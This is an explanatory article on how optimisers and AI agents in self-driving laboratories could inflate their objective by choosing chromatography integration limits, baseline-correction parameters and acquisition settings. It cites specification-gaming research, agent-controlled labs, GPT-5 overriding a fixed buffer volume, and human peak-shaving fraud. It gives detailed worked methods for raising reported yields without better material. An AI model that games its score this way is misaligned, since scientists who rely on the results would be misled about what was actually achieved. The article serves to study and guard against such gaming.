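# Tuning instrument acquisition and processing settings to inflate a laboratory objective

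## How a sample becomes a score, and who sets the instrument

A self-driving laboratory is a group of robots and measuring instruments that an algorithm directs towards a numerical goal, such as a higher chemical yield. The algorithm picks an experiment, the robots carry it out, and the result guides the next pick. The instruments measure yield indirectly. A detector records an electrical signal, and software converts it into a number. That conversion depends on many small choices, such as where a peak ends or how much background to subtract. An algorithm that controls these choices as well as the chemistry can raise its number either by making better material or by settling on instrument and software settings that give the same material a higher reading.

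### From vial to yield

In this illustrative example, a reaction turns a starting material into a product, and complete conversion would give 1.00 millimole of product per litre (1.00 mM). The true yield is 80%, so the vial holds 0.80 mM. The sample conditions, written x, are everything that determines what is in the vial, including the reagents, temperature, reaction time and composition.

A robot injects a little of the liquid into a chromatograph, which pumps it through a packed column so that its components come out one after another. A sensor then measures how much ultraviolet light each component absorbs. As the product passes the sensor, the absorbance rises and falls in a bell-shaped peak, here 100 milli-absorbance units (mAU) high with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The electronics sample this signal several times a second and store a digitised trace, the raw data. The acquisition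 settings, a, are all the choices that take effect while the machine records. They include the injection volume, the wavelength, the detector's gain (its amplification) and the time over which it averages each reading.

The processing settings, q, apply after the trace is recorded. The solvent and a drifting lamp put a floor of about 2 mAU under the trace. Software estimates this floor, called the baseline, and subtracts it using the method the user selected. It then calculates the area under the peak between two integration limits. For a bell-shaped peak, that area is height × standard deviation × √(2π), or 100 × 3 × 2.507 = 752 mAU·s. The software converts the area to a concentration using an earlier calibration, in which a chemist injected a calibrant, a solution with a known concentration of the product, and found that 1.00 mM gives 940 mAU·s. The vial therefore holds 752 / 940 = 0.80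 mM, and the software reports a yield of 80%.

In symbols, with s(t) for the trace, b(t) for the estimated baseline, t₁ and t₂ for the integration limits, k for the calibration factor and c for the concentration at complete conversion:

A = ∫ [s(t) − b(t)] dt, from t₁ to t₂

J(x, a, q) = 100% × A / (k · c)

J, the laboratory objective or score, is the number the optimiser has to raise. The trace s(t) depends on x and a, while b, t₁ and t₂ belong to q. Because k is calculated, it also belongs to q, but it is valid only for the acquisition settings the chemist used to run the calibrant.

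If the chemist now switches off baseline subtraction only for the sample, using the same vial and trace, the 2 mAU floor adds 2 × 30 = 60 mAU·s over the 30-second integration window. This raises the area to 812 mAU·s and the reported yield to 86.4%. Reprocessing the calibrant in the same way would raise its area to 1,000 mAU·s and give a yield of 81.2%, so most of the gain comes from treating the sample and calibrant differently.

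### Score and true value

V(x) is the true value of the property that the score is meant to represent. It depends on x alone, and in the example it is 80%. Inflation is a rise in J at fixed x that does not bring J closer to V. If the integration limits had cut off part of the peak, so that J was 74%, moving them outwards would also have raised J at fixed x, but this would have been a correction because it brought J closer to V. V is known only in tests with a sample of known composition, so in all other cases it takes separate evidence to tell a correction from an inflation.

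Improving the sample differs from tuning the settings because it changes x and raises V along with J. Tuning also differs from inventing data. The inflated score comes from a real trace of a real vial, and each setting behind it may be one that some careful chemists use for good reasons, so an auditor who looks for forged files will find none. How much the auditor can undo depends on the kind of setting. Anyone who holds the raw data can repeat the processing with another q, but a bad choice of a permanently affects the raw data. Once a detector reaches saturation, the reading at which it stops responding to more signal, no later calculation can recover the top of the peak. Somebody has to measure the sample again, if any of it is left.

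Computer scientists call this general pattern specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its author intended. In one of their examples, the designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. They attribute such results to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. This explanation applies well to the laboratory, where an optimiser can end up with baseline subtraction switched off without any notion of deceit. They also describe reward tampering, in which an agent alters the objective itself, for instance by taking over the computer that holds its reward signal. Access to instrument settings falls somewhere between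 the two, because the integration window is part of the formula that computes the score, and an agent with permission to edit it can change how its own results are scored.

### The closed loop

*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the standard procedure for using scores to choose the next experiment with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best conditions in few trials. Starting from a handful of results, the software fits a statistical model that predicts the score, with an uncertainty, for untried conditions. A second formula, called the acquisition function (unrelated to acquisition settings), ranks those conditions, giving credit for both a high predicted score and a large uncertainty. The robots run the top-ranked experiment, the instrument measures the product, and the software computes the score and adds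 it to the model along with the conditions. An early laboratory of this type, the Autonomous Research System, grew carbon nanotubes, examined them by Raman spectroscopy as they grew, and let a planner choose the next growth conditions.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka write each observed score as y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the underlying response of the material and ε is noise. They count the uncertainty from automated data analysis as part of ε, which is reasonable only while the settings stay fixed and the errors scatter in both directions. Once the optimiser may also vary a and q, it can reliably gain 6.4 points by switching off baseline subtraction in the software. That is perhaps more than weeks of work on the chemistry would add, and both gains count equally in the score. They note that the algorithm may propose a second run at a promising condition to confirm it, but this helps little, because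 a second run under the same settings would return about 86% again.

### What agents can already set

In most published self-driving laboratories, humans have kept control of a and q, as they did in a large experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 design recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein using extracts from broken-up cells instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so its brightness indicates how much was made. The objective was the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 chose the reagents and volumes for each well of a 384-well plate, and a program called a validation schema checked every design against written rules and rejected those the robots could not execute.

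Humans fixed the rest of the chain. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. The final reading used an excitation wavelength of 485 nm, an emission wavelength of 535 nm and an average of 30 flashes per well. Three columns on each plate held purified protein at 15 known concentrations in triplicate, and software fitted a calibration curve through them. The software could discard outliers and choose between linear and logarithmic values, but it made these choices by minimizing the error on the standards, which has no link to the cost per gram. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty described the same division of labour in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). She said that people set the objective and the guardrails, GPT-5 set the details of the experiments, and the automated laboratory carried them out.

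The score in this work depended heavily on the plate reader. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction divided by the titre, the grams of protein in that litre. The earlier record, from Michael Jewett's laboratory, was $1,676 / 2.4 = $698 per gram, and GPT-5's best recipe reached $422 at a titre of 3.04 grams per litre. If the reader had overstated that titre by 10%, the same reaction would have scored $384. GPT-5 had no way to cause such an error. From the fourth of the six rounds on, the team showed it raw fluorescence values, the quality of each calibration fit and the instrument parameters, but it could only read them.

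In one plate design, GPT-5 tried to overwrite the required 2 microlitres of base buffer to fit in more of other reagents, which took the reaction above its 20-microlitre total. OpenAI's Yunxin Joy Jiao described a similar tendency in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, saying that when GPT-5 got access to new reagents, "it tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could". The protocol fixed the buffer volume, but the schema didn't enforce it, and the flaw was discovered only after the plate had run. The team then added the missing check. Smith and colleagues class the incident as one of two design flaws in 480 plates, and it concerned the sample, not the measurement.

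*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that uses six language-model agents. One agent reads an instrument's technical documentation, turns the instrument's functions into short commands, and writes the code that runs it. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools reaction tubes, the commands are "set_temp" and "start". When the team asked for the best yield of enzymatic DNA synthesis, the agents changed a washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the building blocks. The yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0% over four rounds of changes. A fifth round, which shortened the reaction, lowered the yield slightly, and the agents stopped.

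All of those changes fall under x, and a second instrument supports the result. Gel electrophoresis gave an average yield of 97.7% per step, while sequencing found deletions, insertions and substitutions that add up to 2.7%, a close match for two such different measurements. In a separate diagnostic test, the user, not the agents, set the five-minute interval between fluorescence readings and the value of 3,000 above which a sample counted as positive. AutoDNA is relevant here because no human had listed the variables for the synthesis. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the agents may find dimensions that experts overlook. It also means that only the agents' own judgement kept measurement settings out of the search, at least where an instrument's documentation offers them. The system has since grown. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, a Japanese account of the version that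 *Nature* published on 4 November 2026, reports a DNA data-storage run of 11,382 device operations, with people restocking reagents and maintaining the machines.

In at least one case, an AI system has already chosen processing settings. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving the company's model Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine quality check. One file came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which yields a spectrum whose peak areas show how many hydrogen atoms are in each position of a molecule. The other came from liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates a sample as in the example above and also weighs the molecules. The laboratory had already made and measured the compound, so Claude could not change x or a. The NMR prompt listed the operations (Fourier transform,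 phase correction, baseline correction, peak picking, integration) but gave no parameters for them, and the LC-MS prompt asked only for processed chromatograms, spectra and a summary. Claude could therefore choose the integration limits and the baseline method.

Claude chose well, getting hydrogen counts within 0.08 of the laboratory's and a purity of 96.4% against the laboratory's 96.33%. Before analysing the LC-MS file, it checked that it had decoded the format correctly by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. The result covers only one compound, in a company's test of its own product, and the task did not reward high purity. The agreement is evidence of Claude's skill with q, but it does not show what Claude would do with the same freedom in a loop that rewards purity.

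The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) gives AI agents the broadest access to acquisition settings so far. Anthropic developed it with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus and released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026, according to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026). MHS is a common driver, the software layer between a computer and a device. It reduces each device to simple commands, "read" for a value such as the temperature and "write" to change it. Users describe the device in plain language, alone or in an interview with an agent, and the driver compiles a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Any language model can then operate any device that has a programming interface and adjust parameters while an experiment runs.

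A write command works the same way whether it changes the sample or the measurement. "Set temperature" changes the sample, so it belongs to x. On a plate reader or microscope whose interface exposes gain or exposure time, a command to set either one would change the measurement and belong to a. Among Anthropic's partners, Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments with an agent controlling a plate reader and a liquid handler, and MBF Bioscience is building a driver for ScanImage, the software that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. Anthropic's short accounts of these projects do not list the settings the agents could write. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of AI agents, places MHS among first-party previews. Such previews are good evidence that a system exists and of how its makers designed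 it, but weak evidence of how it performs for other users.

Anthropic says the work still needs expert oversight. Researchers at Genentech had to guide Claude to see that errors from foaming samples were a physical failure, not a software bug. An agent that makes the same mistake and has write access to the settings may well change them to try to fix a problem in the sample. The safety limits in the reference file would not necessarily stop it, because a limit that protects a detector from damage can still allow gains that produce wrong readings. The agent has no narrower range for valid measurement unless the user who describes the device adds one.

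## Peak integration: where a peak starts and ends

The integration limits t₁ and t₂ determine how much of a trace counts as product. Chromatography software sets them automatically, using a few parameters that a user, or an agent with access to the software, can change. These parameters matter because peaks in real traces seldom have a clear starting point.

### How software finds a peak

The most basic method uses slope, as Blanc, Wätzig and Sänger-van de Griend (2025) describe in *Peak Integration of Electropherograms in GMP and Research Labs*. The software divides the trace into short intervals and compares the slope from one interval to the next. It marks the start of a peak once the signal climbs more steeply than a limit the user has chosen, and the end where the trace levels out after coming back down. Some programs call the limit the slope sensitivity, and others the threshold.

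The user also sets the expected peak width, in seconds, which helps the software tell a peak from a spike of noise. The software ignores any peak whose area is below a chosen minimum. Timed events change the integration rules at chosen times in the run. A common one, "inhibit integration", stops integration between two times, which is useful where the solvent produces a peak.

The slope limit alone can cut the reported area of a small peak by more than half. The 100 mAU product peak from the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.05 minutes and an area of 12.5 mAU·min. If the true baseline is flat and there is no noise, software that starts and ends the peak where the slope passes 50 mAU per minute, then draws a straight baseline between those two points, reports 98% of the true area. With the same settings and no noise, it reports just 46% of the area of a peak that is equally wide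 but only 5 mAU high, because the smaller peak has already reached a third of its height when its slope reaches 50 mAU per minute. With a limit above about 61 mAU per minute, the software would miss the smaller peak.

If the user lowers the limit to 5 mAU per minute, the reported area of the small peak more than doubles, to 96% of the true value, while the large peak hardly changes. This is a correction, so the doubling of a weak signal after a settings change isn't proof of anything improper. Blanc and colleagues point out that peaks of different sizes need different slope limits, and that one limit may fail even within a single batch. In a stability study, which tests a stored drug over months, the same impurity can be tiny in an early sample and large in a late one.

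### Widening the window

The two peaks respond very differently if the software leaves the 2 mAU floor from the earlier example in the trace. With b for this offset, w for the width of the window, h for the height of the peak and σ for its standard deviation, the relative error is:

error = b · w / (h · σ · √(2π))

A window of 0.30 minutes covers three standard deviations on each side and captures nearly all of the peak. It also adds 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 mAU·min of offset, about 5% of the area of the 100 mAU peak. A window of 1.0 minute adds 2.0 mAU·min, or 16%, although the extra 0.70 minutes contain practically no product. The 5 mAU peak has a true area of only 0.63 mAU·min, so the 0.30-minute window adds about 96%, and the 1.0-minute window makes the reported area more than four times the true area.

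Processing the calibrant the same way helps much less here than it did in the earlier example. A calibrant with a 100 mAU peak also gains about 5% in the 0.30-minute window, so dividing by it still leaves the 5 mAU peak about 87% too high. The error cancels only when the two peaks are similar in size.

The offset adds the same area to every peak, so it inflates weak peaks most in relative terms. On the yield scale of the earlier example, where a 100 mAU peak means 80%, the extra 0.60 mAU·min adds 3.8 percentage points at any peak height, so a true yield of 4% becomes 7.8%. An optimiser scored on percentage points gains equally from strong and weak samples, while one scored on fold improvement gains far more from weak ones. Early in a search, when most conditions give only a trace of product, 3.8 points may well exceed the real differences between conditions. Applying the same wide window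 to every sample would preserve their order, but an optimiser that picks the window sample by sample can change it.

A narrow integration window can also raise a score that is a ratio. Downes, Kasumov and colleagues (2020), in *Isotope Fractionation during Gas Chromatography Can Enhance Mass Spectrometry-Based Measures of 2H-Labeling*, measured labelling of the amino acid alanine with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Molecules with deuterium leave a gas chromatograph slightly ahead of ordinary ones, so the front edge of the peak is richer in them. By integrating only a slice of that front edge, they raised the apparent labelling about 9-fold for molecules with one deuterium atom and about 189-fold for molecules with four. They also simulated two peaks of equal size, whose true ratio is 1, and measured a ratio of 8.8 for one slice of the front edge, 16.7 for a narrower slice and 29.2 for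 a single point.

Downes and colleagues did this openly and for a good reason. Integrating the whole peak gave results too scattered to reveal small amounts of deuterium, while integrating the front edge gave steadier ones. They add that finding the true enrichment requires running known standards in parallel and integrating them between the same limits. Without the standards, an optimiser set to maximise labelling could increase the reported value ninefold by changing the two integration limits.

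### Dividing overlapping peaks

Two substances often leave the column so close together that the signal never returns to the baseline between them. The software then has to split the area, and it offers several ways of doing so:

- A perpendicular drop is a vertical line from the valley between the peaks down to the baseline. When a small peak sits on the tail of a large one, the small peak also receives the slice of tail beneath it.
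- A tangent skim is a straight line drawn under the small peak, along the tail of the large one. Only the area above the line counts as the small peak. An exponential skim uses a curve that follows the tail more closely.
- Valley to valley draws the baseline from one low point of the trace to the next, even where those points lie well above the true baseline, and so removes area from both peaks.

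Blanc and colleagues applied these methods to a single trace with a small impurity peak next to a main peak. The impurity's true area was 0.100% of the total. The perpendicular drop gave 0.104%, the exponential skim 0.071%, the tangent skim 0.041% and valley to valley 0.028%, so the highest result was 3.7 times the lowest. None of the four methods is exact, and their ranking by accuracy depends on how well the peaks separate and how long the main peak's tail is.

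How much an optimiser can gain from this depends on the score. The purity of the main substance rises only from 99.896% to 99.972%. But if the laboratory rejects samples with more than, say, 0.05% of the impurity, switching from the perpendicular drop to valley to valley makes a failing sample pass. Blanc and colleagues consider overestimating an impurity generally safest for the patient in drug purity tests. The perpendicular drop provides that safety only when the small peak is the impurity. A chemist looking for a new reaction often has a small product peak on the tail of a large peak of leftover starting material, and there the perpendicular drop makes the result look better than it is.

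### Leaving small peaks out of the total

Many laboratories report area percent, which is the product's peak area as a percentage of the total area of all the peaks the software counts. This is convenient because it needs no calibrant and small differences in injection volume largely cancel out. But the score also depends on every other counted peak, so an optimiser can raise it without altering the product peak.

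Suppose the product has an area of 80 units, the starting material 15, and ten impurities 0.5 each. The total is 100, so the product scores 80%. Raising the minimum area from 0.4 to 0.6 units removes all ten impurities from the total, and the score rises to 80 / 95 = 84%. An optimiser trying values at random would find no effect up to 0.5 and then a sudden gain of four points. The setting is legitimately used to keep noise out of the total, and a reader cannot tell from the value 0.6 alone that it also excluded ten real substances.

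Fixing the minimum area doesn't fully prevent this. If the laboratory fixes it at 0.3 units and the optimiser halves the injection volume, every peak's area halves. The impurities fall to 0.25 units each, the software drops them, and the product's score is 40 / 47.5, or 84% again. The laboratory has to fix the injection volume as well, or define the minimum as a share of the total area.

Inhibiting integration while the starting material comes out has a larger effect, raising the score to 80 / 85 = 94%, or to 100% when combined with the higher minimum area. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found extensive use of this function at an Indian manufacturer of drug ingredients. According to its warning letter, *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II) MARCS-CMS 518434* (2017), the company's software inhibited integration during four periods of a test for impurities on batches awaiting release.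 FDA objected that the company had no scientific justification for this and that the practice could mask impurities. The letter doesn't establish that anyone chose the four periods to hide a particular peak. FDA closed the matter in November 2017, writing that the company appeared to have addressed the deviations.

### How far experts disagree

Having an expert check the limits works only as well as experts agree with each other. The best evidence on how well they agree comes from capillary electrophoresis, which pulls molecules through a thin tube with an electric field. It produces a trace much like a chromatogram, though often with a wavier baseline and less symmetrical peaks.

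Blanc and colleagues show three ways of integrating one such trace, from an antibody drug, with a blank run to indicate the true baseline. They judge that two of the three probably leave out real peak area, and prefer the third, which combines valley-to-valley integration with a common baseline under several peaks. They concede that people may debate which is most accurate, and ask laboratories above all to be consistent. They compare the three by eye and do not quantify the error.

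For *Improvement of Peak Integration in Capillary Electrophoresis*, Krompholz, Blanc and colleagues (2026) collected 227 difficult traces from companies and other institutions and asked 19 experts to mark where each peak began and ended. Each trace went to at least five or six experts. For the four main peaks of one trace, they compared the widest limits any expert chose with the narrowest, and the largest resulting area with the smallest.

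| Peak's share of total area | Widest time span exceeds narrowest by | Largest area exceeds smallest by |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 211% | 5.94% |
| 1.48% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.56% | 131% | 115% |
| 0.29% | 61.6% | 72.2% |

The experts disagreed most about the width of the dominant peak, and their widest span was about three times the narrowest. This hardly affected the peak's area, because the disputed stretches lay close to the baseline. For the small peaks, an expert's choice of limits could change the area by half or more. Peak size explains only part of the disagreement over area, since the 0.56% peak produced a wider spread than the 0.29% peak. Krompholz and colleagues also found that experts diverged more on asymmetric peaks.

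An agent that always picked the most generous limits drawn by any expert could therefore raise a small product peak by 50% to 115% over the most cautious reading, and a reviewer would struggle to call any single choice wrong. This range probably overstates how much an agent could inflate a peak in routine work. It comes from one trace in a collection chosen for its difficulty, and the experts did not know what the samples were or what the analysis was for. That knowledge would have settled some disputes, such as whether an early peak belongs to the sample or to the instrument. Because nobody knows the true areas, the study measures how much the experts disagreed rather than how wrong they were. The final reference limits are a consensus, which Krompholz and colleagues describe as provisional.

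Experts were not fully consistent with themselves. The organisers had hidden duplicates among the traces, and in an example they present, an expert placed the limits differently the second time and changed their decision on whether to count a shoulder (a small peak merged into the side of a larger one). Participants who used the project's own program, which allowed closer zoom, tended to mark more peaks than those who used Excel, though experience and ease of use may explain part of the difference. Under area percent, every extra small peak lowers the product's score, so a reviewer's zoom level can change the result.

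Peak areas can still vary widely when software, rather than a reviewer, sets the integration limits. Krompholz and colleagues had a simple mixture of three compounds measured ten times under constant conditions. With one commercial program's automatic limits, the peak areas had relative standard deviations (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 15% to 24%. When the team placed the limits by hand under its agreed rules, the range was 6% to 9%. In another series of 21 traces, an earlier version of the widely used program Empower did well on the main peak, with 1.36% against 1.01% for the expert limits, but several small peaks varied by more than 20%. Low scatter doesn't prove that the areas are right, since the limits can be wrong in the same way each time. Still, these results make it hard to treat a program's default limits as a neutral reference for measuring inflation.

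### Analysts who integrated to pass

Blanc and colleagues write that analysts should integrate without regard to the final result or the product's specification. An optimiser that searches over integration settings instead keeps whichever settings give the best result. Human analysts have done this too, and regulators have documented it for decades.

One early account is the *Open letter to the environmental analytical laboratory community* (2001) from the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Inspector General was particularly concerned about analysts who used improper manual integration, moving a peak's limits by hand, to make failed quality-control checks appear to pass. Environmental chemists call it peak shaving when an analyst trims area off a peak for this purpose. The checks included calibrations and surrogate recoveries.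 In a surrogate recovery, a laboratory adds a known amount of another compound to each sample and confirms that the instrument finds roughly that amount.

A small trim can turn a fail into a pass. If a laboratory accepts recoveries between 70% and 130%, a surrogate at 134% fails, but trimming 4% off its peak area brings it to just under 129%. That 4% is less than the 6% by which the experts in the electrophoresis study differed on their easiest peak. The trimming is fraud because the analyst chose where the peak started and ended in order to get a pass. The Inspector General's investigations often found several analysts doing this sort of thing with many methods over several years, which could put all of a laboratory's data in doubt.

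The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Promising Techniques Identified to Improve Drinking Water Laboratory Integrity* (2006) reported 58 laboratory fraud cases in 2005, up from 44 the year before. Just under 30% of them involved laboratories that test public drinking water. In one case, investigators found altered calibrations and manipulated surrogates at a laboratory whose results covered water for 1.8 million people and 12 hospitals. The office knew of no illness in the United States traced to such practices, but noted that outbreak investigations generally don't examine the laboratory's procedures. The true frequency of such practices is unknown. Auditors in Arizona, who searched harder than most, found severe problems at about one in seven of the laboratories they audited, and those problems weren't limited to integration.

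*Environmental lab analyst enters guilty plea to falsifying test results charge*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, describes an analyst who made failed quality-control tests look successful on nine occasions between 2012 and 2015. He manipulated the tuning and calibration of the process; the prosecutors do not mention integration. Hiding the failures let him get more work done, because he avoided shutting down his instruments for repair and retesting the samples. He had no stake in whether a given sample turned out clean or polluted. An automated laboratory would give an agent much the same incentive if it rewarded throughput and treated quality control as a check to pass.

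Poor integration can also persist without any sign of intent. FDA's warning letter to a Pennsylvania drug maker, *KVK-Tech, Inc MARCS-CMS 592387* (2020), concerns overlapping impurity peaks in capsules of phentermine, a weight-loss drug. In 2016 the company noticed that the way its analysts integrated these peaks might misstate the impurities, and it retrained them that May. In December an analyst again used an unsuitable integration method on one lot. The lot would have exceeded its impurity limits with the appropriate method. A second reviewer missed the mistake, and the lot stayed on the market until it failed a test in June 2017.

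FDA reports that KVK-Tech's written procedure contained an example with incorrect integration parameters that would understate impurities. The quality unit had approved the procedure after promising to fix the problem. FDA doesn't accuse the analyst of trying different limits until the lot passed. A frozen method makes samples comparable, but it can repeat an error like this in every sample. An agent that followed the approved example would have underreported impurities.

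## Baseline correction and smoothing

The area of a peak depends on what the software subtracts between the integration limits, even when those limits are fixed. At each moment the detector records a single number, the sum of the sample's signal, a background and random noise. In the earlier example, the background came from the solvent and a drifting lamp. In Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances from the laser light they scatter, it may come from fluorescence in the reaction mixture or from the glass wall of the reactor.

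Running a blank measures some of the background directly, but it can change between runs. Blanc and colleagues describe electrophoresis runs in which the waves in the baseline shifted over time at a different rate from the peaks, so a blank from the start of a series no longer matches the samples at the end. Software therefore often estimates the background from the sample's own trace, assuming that the background changes slowly along the trace and that peaks are narrow.

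Many different curves fit that assumption. Suppose a hump 3 mAU high and several minutes wide lies under the product peak from the earlier example. A flexible curve follows the hump and removes it, but a stiffer one leaves it in the 30-second integration window, where it adds 90 mAU·s, or 9.6 percentage points of yield. An analyst cannot tell from the trace alone which curve is right. *Posthandling Spectral Information Enhancement for Single Cell Raman Molecular Mapping Analysis* calls baselines of this kind "purely mathematical constructs", in contrast to a background made up of the Raman signal of the substrate and the growth medium.

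### Asymmetric least squares

One of the most widely used ways to draw such a curve is asymmetric least squares, which Eilers and Boelens (2005), in *Baseline Correction with Asymmetric Least Squares Smoothing*, set out in about ten lines of code. The software looks for the baseline z that minimises

S = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ Σ (zᵢ − 2zᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ₋₂)²

In this formula, y is the recorded trace and i indexes its data points. The first sum measures how far the baseline lies from the trace. The second adds up squared second differences, which are zero along a straight line and grow as the curve bends, so a larger λ gives a stiffer baseline. The weight wᵢ is p where the trace lies above the baseline and 1 − p where it lies below. With p = 0.01, a point 1 mAU below the curve adds 99 times as much to the first sum as a point 1 mAU above it. The curve that minimizes the total therefore runs along the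 bottom of the trace, and the peaks barely lift it.

The weights and the curve depend on each other, so the software updates them in turn. It first fits a smooth curve to all the points, including those in peaks. Then it gives every point above that curve the weight p, refits, and repeats until the weights stop changing, usually within 5 to 10 rounds.

Eilers and Boelens found that p between 0.001 and 0.1 and λ between 100 and 10⁹ generally work for traces with upward peaks. Their own examples used λ values across this wide range, with 10⁵ for a gas chromatogram, 10⁹ for a mass spectrum and 100 for an infrared spectrum. They had no general method for choosing p and λ and wrote that human judgement would usually be needed.

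### How stiffness changes a peak

*Supervised and Penalized Baseline Correction* (2023) notes that when λ is close to zero, the baseline follows the trace almost exactly, and subtracting it leaves only small noise around zero. When λ is enormous, the baseline is a straight line. Between these extremes, a rough rule from the formula is that the baseline under a peak can bend over a distance of about (λ/p)^¼ data points, because every point there has the weight p. With λ = 10⁵ and p = 0.01, that distance is 56 points, and a peak with a standard deviation of 10 points hardly lifts the baseline. With λ = 100, it is only 10 points, so the baseline climbs into the peak and the subtraction removes signal from real product.

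The smoothness penalty is calculated over data points, so its effect depends on the sampling rate. If the detector samples twice as fast, the same peak covers twice as many points, and λ has to be 16 times larger to give the same baseline. An optimiser that can choose the sampling rate can therefore change the baseline even if the laboratory fixes λ.

Gkountanas, Dagla and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Correction for HPLC Chromatograms by Using Free Open-Source Software*, varied the baseline settings and recorded the peak areas of two impurities to measure how much the settings affect small peaks. Their values of 3, 4 and 5 for the first setting are presumably λ of 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁵, because the R code by Liland and Mevik, in *Asymmetric Least Squares*, takes the base-ten exponent of λ as input. The table gives the results for one impurity at 1.8 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL), the lowest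 concentration their method can quantify. The last column gives the concentration calculated from each area with their published calibration line, which fits the middle settings.

| λ | p | Reported area | Concentration read off the line (µg/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.04 | 0.0230 | 0.75 |
| 10⁴ | 0.05 | 0.0367 | 1.8 |
| 10⁵ | 0.04 | 0.0594 | 3.5 |

The same solution can thus appear to have less than half or nearly twice its true concentration. Raising a third setting from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes nearly tripled the area again at λ = 10⁵. Raising p from 0.04 to 0.06 lowered the area by only 9% at λ = 10³ and 15% at λ = 10⁵.

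As with the integration window, an optimiser gains most by choosing λ separately for each sample while keeping one fixed calibration line. A stiff baseline (high λ) helps if the score is the amount of a product, but a flexible one may help if the score is purity, because it shrinks weak peaks most. Raising λ from 10³ to 10⁵ increased the impurity's peak area by 158% at 1.8 µg/mL, but by only 52% at a higher concentration.

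### How a blank acquires an area

A small p stops peaks from lifting the baseline, but it treats noise just as asymmetrically. Eilers and Boelens show this with 99 numbers spaced evenly between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, the fitted level is the mean, 0.50. It falls to 0.25 at p = 0.1 and to 0.035 at p = 0.001, close to the lowest number.

The same happens in a trace that contains only noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the baseline is stiff, the fitted baseline settles below the true one by 1.14 standard deviations of the noise at p = 0.05, 1.72 at p = 0.01 and 2.44 at p = 0.001. Subtracting it leaves the whole trace slightly above zero. With noise of 0.5 mAU and software that integrates everything in the 30-second window, a blank has an area of 26 mAU·s at p = 0.01 and 37 mAU·s at p = 0.001. On the yield scale of the earlier example, these areas correspond to yields of 2.7%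 and 3.9% from a vial with no product.

This false area grows in proportion to the noise. Doubling the noise to 1 mAU raises the blank's yield at p = 0.01 to 5.5%, so an optimiser could gain a few percentage points by making the measurement noisier, for instance by averaging each reading over a shorter time.

The value of p can drift downwards even when nobody is seeking a high yield. A programmer might reasonably let the software choose the p that gives the smallest weighted error of fit. Eilers and Boelens tried to include p in such an automatic search and found that the error depends strongly on p. For their 99 numbers, the weighted sum of squares falls from 4.04 at p = 0.5 to 0.03 at p = 0.001, even though the fitted level moves away from the centre of the data. Software that minimised this error would select a tiny p and add false area to every sample.

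There are simple remedies for a baseline that runs beneath the noise. Eilers and Boelens suggest plotting a histogram of the differences between trace and baseline, then adjusting p until the noise centres on zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline correction for FAST radio recombination lines*, subtract the median of the corrected trace as an extra step. They also describe a later variant, asymmetrically reweighted penalised least squares (arPLS), which gives points just above the baseline nearly full weight so that the curve runs through the noise. None of these remedies can determine whether a broad hump belongs to the sample.

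### Errors in published comparisons

Liu and colleagues needed a baseline correction method for a radio telescope, where ripples in the receiver hide faint emission lines from hydrogen gas. These lines are peaks on a background, so the results are relevant to chemistry too. The team simulated 10,000 spectra for each method and condition, with known peaks and baselines, and tuned each method to give its best results. The peak was five times the ripple's amplitude and five times the noise's standard deviation in the easier condition, and three times each in the harder one. Two of the four methods varied the stiffness of the fitted baseline along the spectrum: asPLS, an existing method, and rrlPLS, which the team built for its own data.

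| Method | Mean change in peak height, easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric least squares | −9.6% | −11.5% |
| arPLS | −8.0% | −16.8% |
| asPLS | −2.2% | −4.7% |
| rrlPLS | −3.3% | −6.6% |

All four methods lowered the peak on average, even after being tuned against the known correct answer. Their ranking changed with the noise, since arPLS did better than ordinary asymmetric least squares in the easier condition and worse in the harder one. The asPLS method had the smallest average loss, but its results varied the most.

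These figures are for height, and area can shrink more. The team also added artificial lines of known size to real telescope data and processed everything with rrlPLS. The strongest line lost 35% of its height and narrowed from 25 to 15.6 km/s, so its area (height times width) fell by about 59%. The faintest line gained 19% in height, within the uncertainty of the fit, but lost about 17% of its area. An older method, a cubic polynomial, narrowed the lines about as much, so Liu and colleagues suspect that leftover ripples caused the narrowing.

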